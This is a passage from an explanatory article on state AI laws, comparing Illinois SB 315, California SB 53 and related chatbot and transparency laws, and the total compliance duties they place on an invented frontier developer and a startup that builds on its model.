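Some of the people behind the Illinois law want more AI regulation. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said that outside evaluators should eventually judge whether a model is ready for release, since a company could follow its own framework and still release something dangerous, according to Capitol News Illinois. That would make the law stricter on the same subject. Representative Didech, the House sponsor, named medical care and education as areas where legislators should examine AI's risks. Those would be new subjects,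 but he did not say that they belonged in SB 315. Edly-Allen's remark to Schweikert that "this is not one and done" referred to the whole package, so it suggests more AI legislation but not whether legislators will add it to SB 315 or pass it separately.

### The total burden on a company

For a company, the number of duties usually matters more than the number of bills. Halden, as a large frontier developer with a popular chatbot, could have all of these duties in California:

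- publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents under SB 53;
- document its training data under AB 2013;
- follow the rules on suicide, self-harm and minors in SB 243, if its chatbot counts as a companion;
- give users a free tool for detecting AI-generated content under the California AI Transparency Act, which legislators delayed until August 2026;
- have a person involved before it fires an employee on the advice of AI.

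Only the first of these comes from the frontier law. Halden's lawyers would take little comfort in SB 53 having stayed narrow, because they would also have to meet New York's shorter deadline for incident reports and, from 2028, deal with Illinois's auditors.

Pebble, the small invented homework service that rents Halden's model, has no duties under SB 53, but it may have to follow a different chatbot law in each state where it has users. Engine regards this inconsistency as the central problem. It also worries about frontier laws because startups build on the models those laws cover. Halden could raise its prices or withdraw a model to comply, which would affect Pebble, but Pebble's direct costs come from chatbot and consumer laws.

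The critics are therefore right that a narrow frontier law does not mean light regulation overall. But this differs from the claim that safety bills attract unrelated provisions, and defeating a safety bill would do little to reduce overall regulation. Without SB 53, Halden would still have to document its training data and follow the chatbot rules, and Pebble's position would hardly change.

Companies may have reason to prefer one broad law to several narrow ones. MultiState notes that only the attorney general can enforce the safety duties in the three frontier laws. SB 316 would also have let private individuals sue, and SB 317 would have let people who suffered damages do the same. If Illinois had put its chatbot rules into SB 315 and kept that bill's enforcement section, companies would have faced extra duties but no new private lawsuits.
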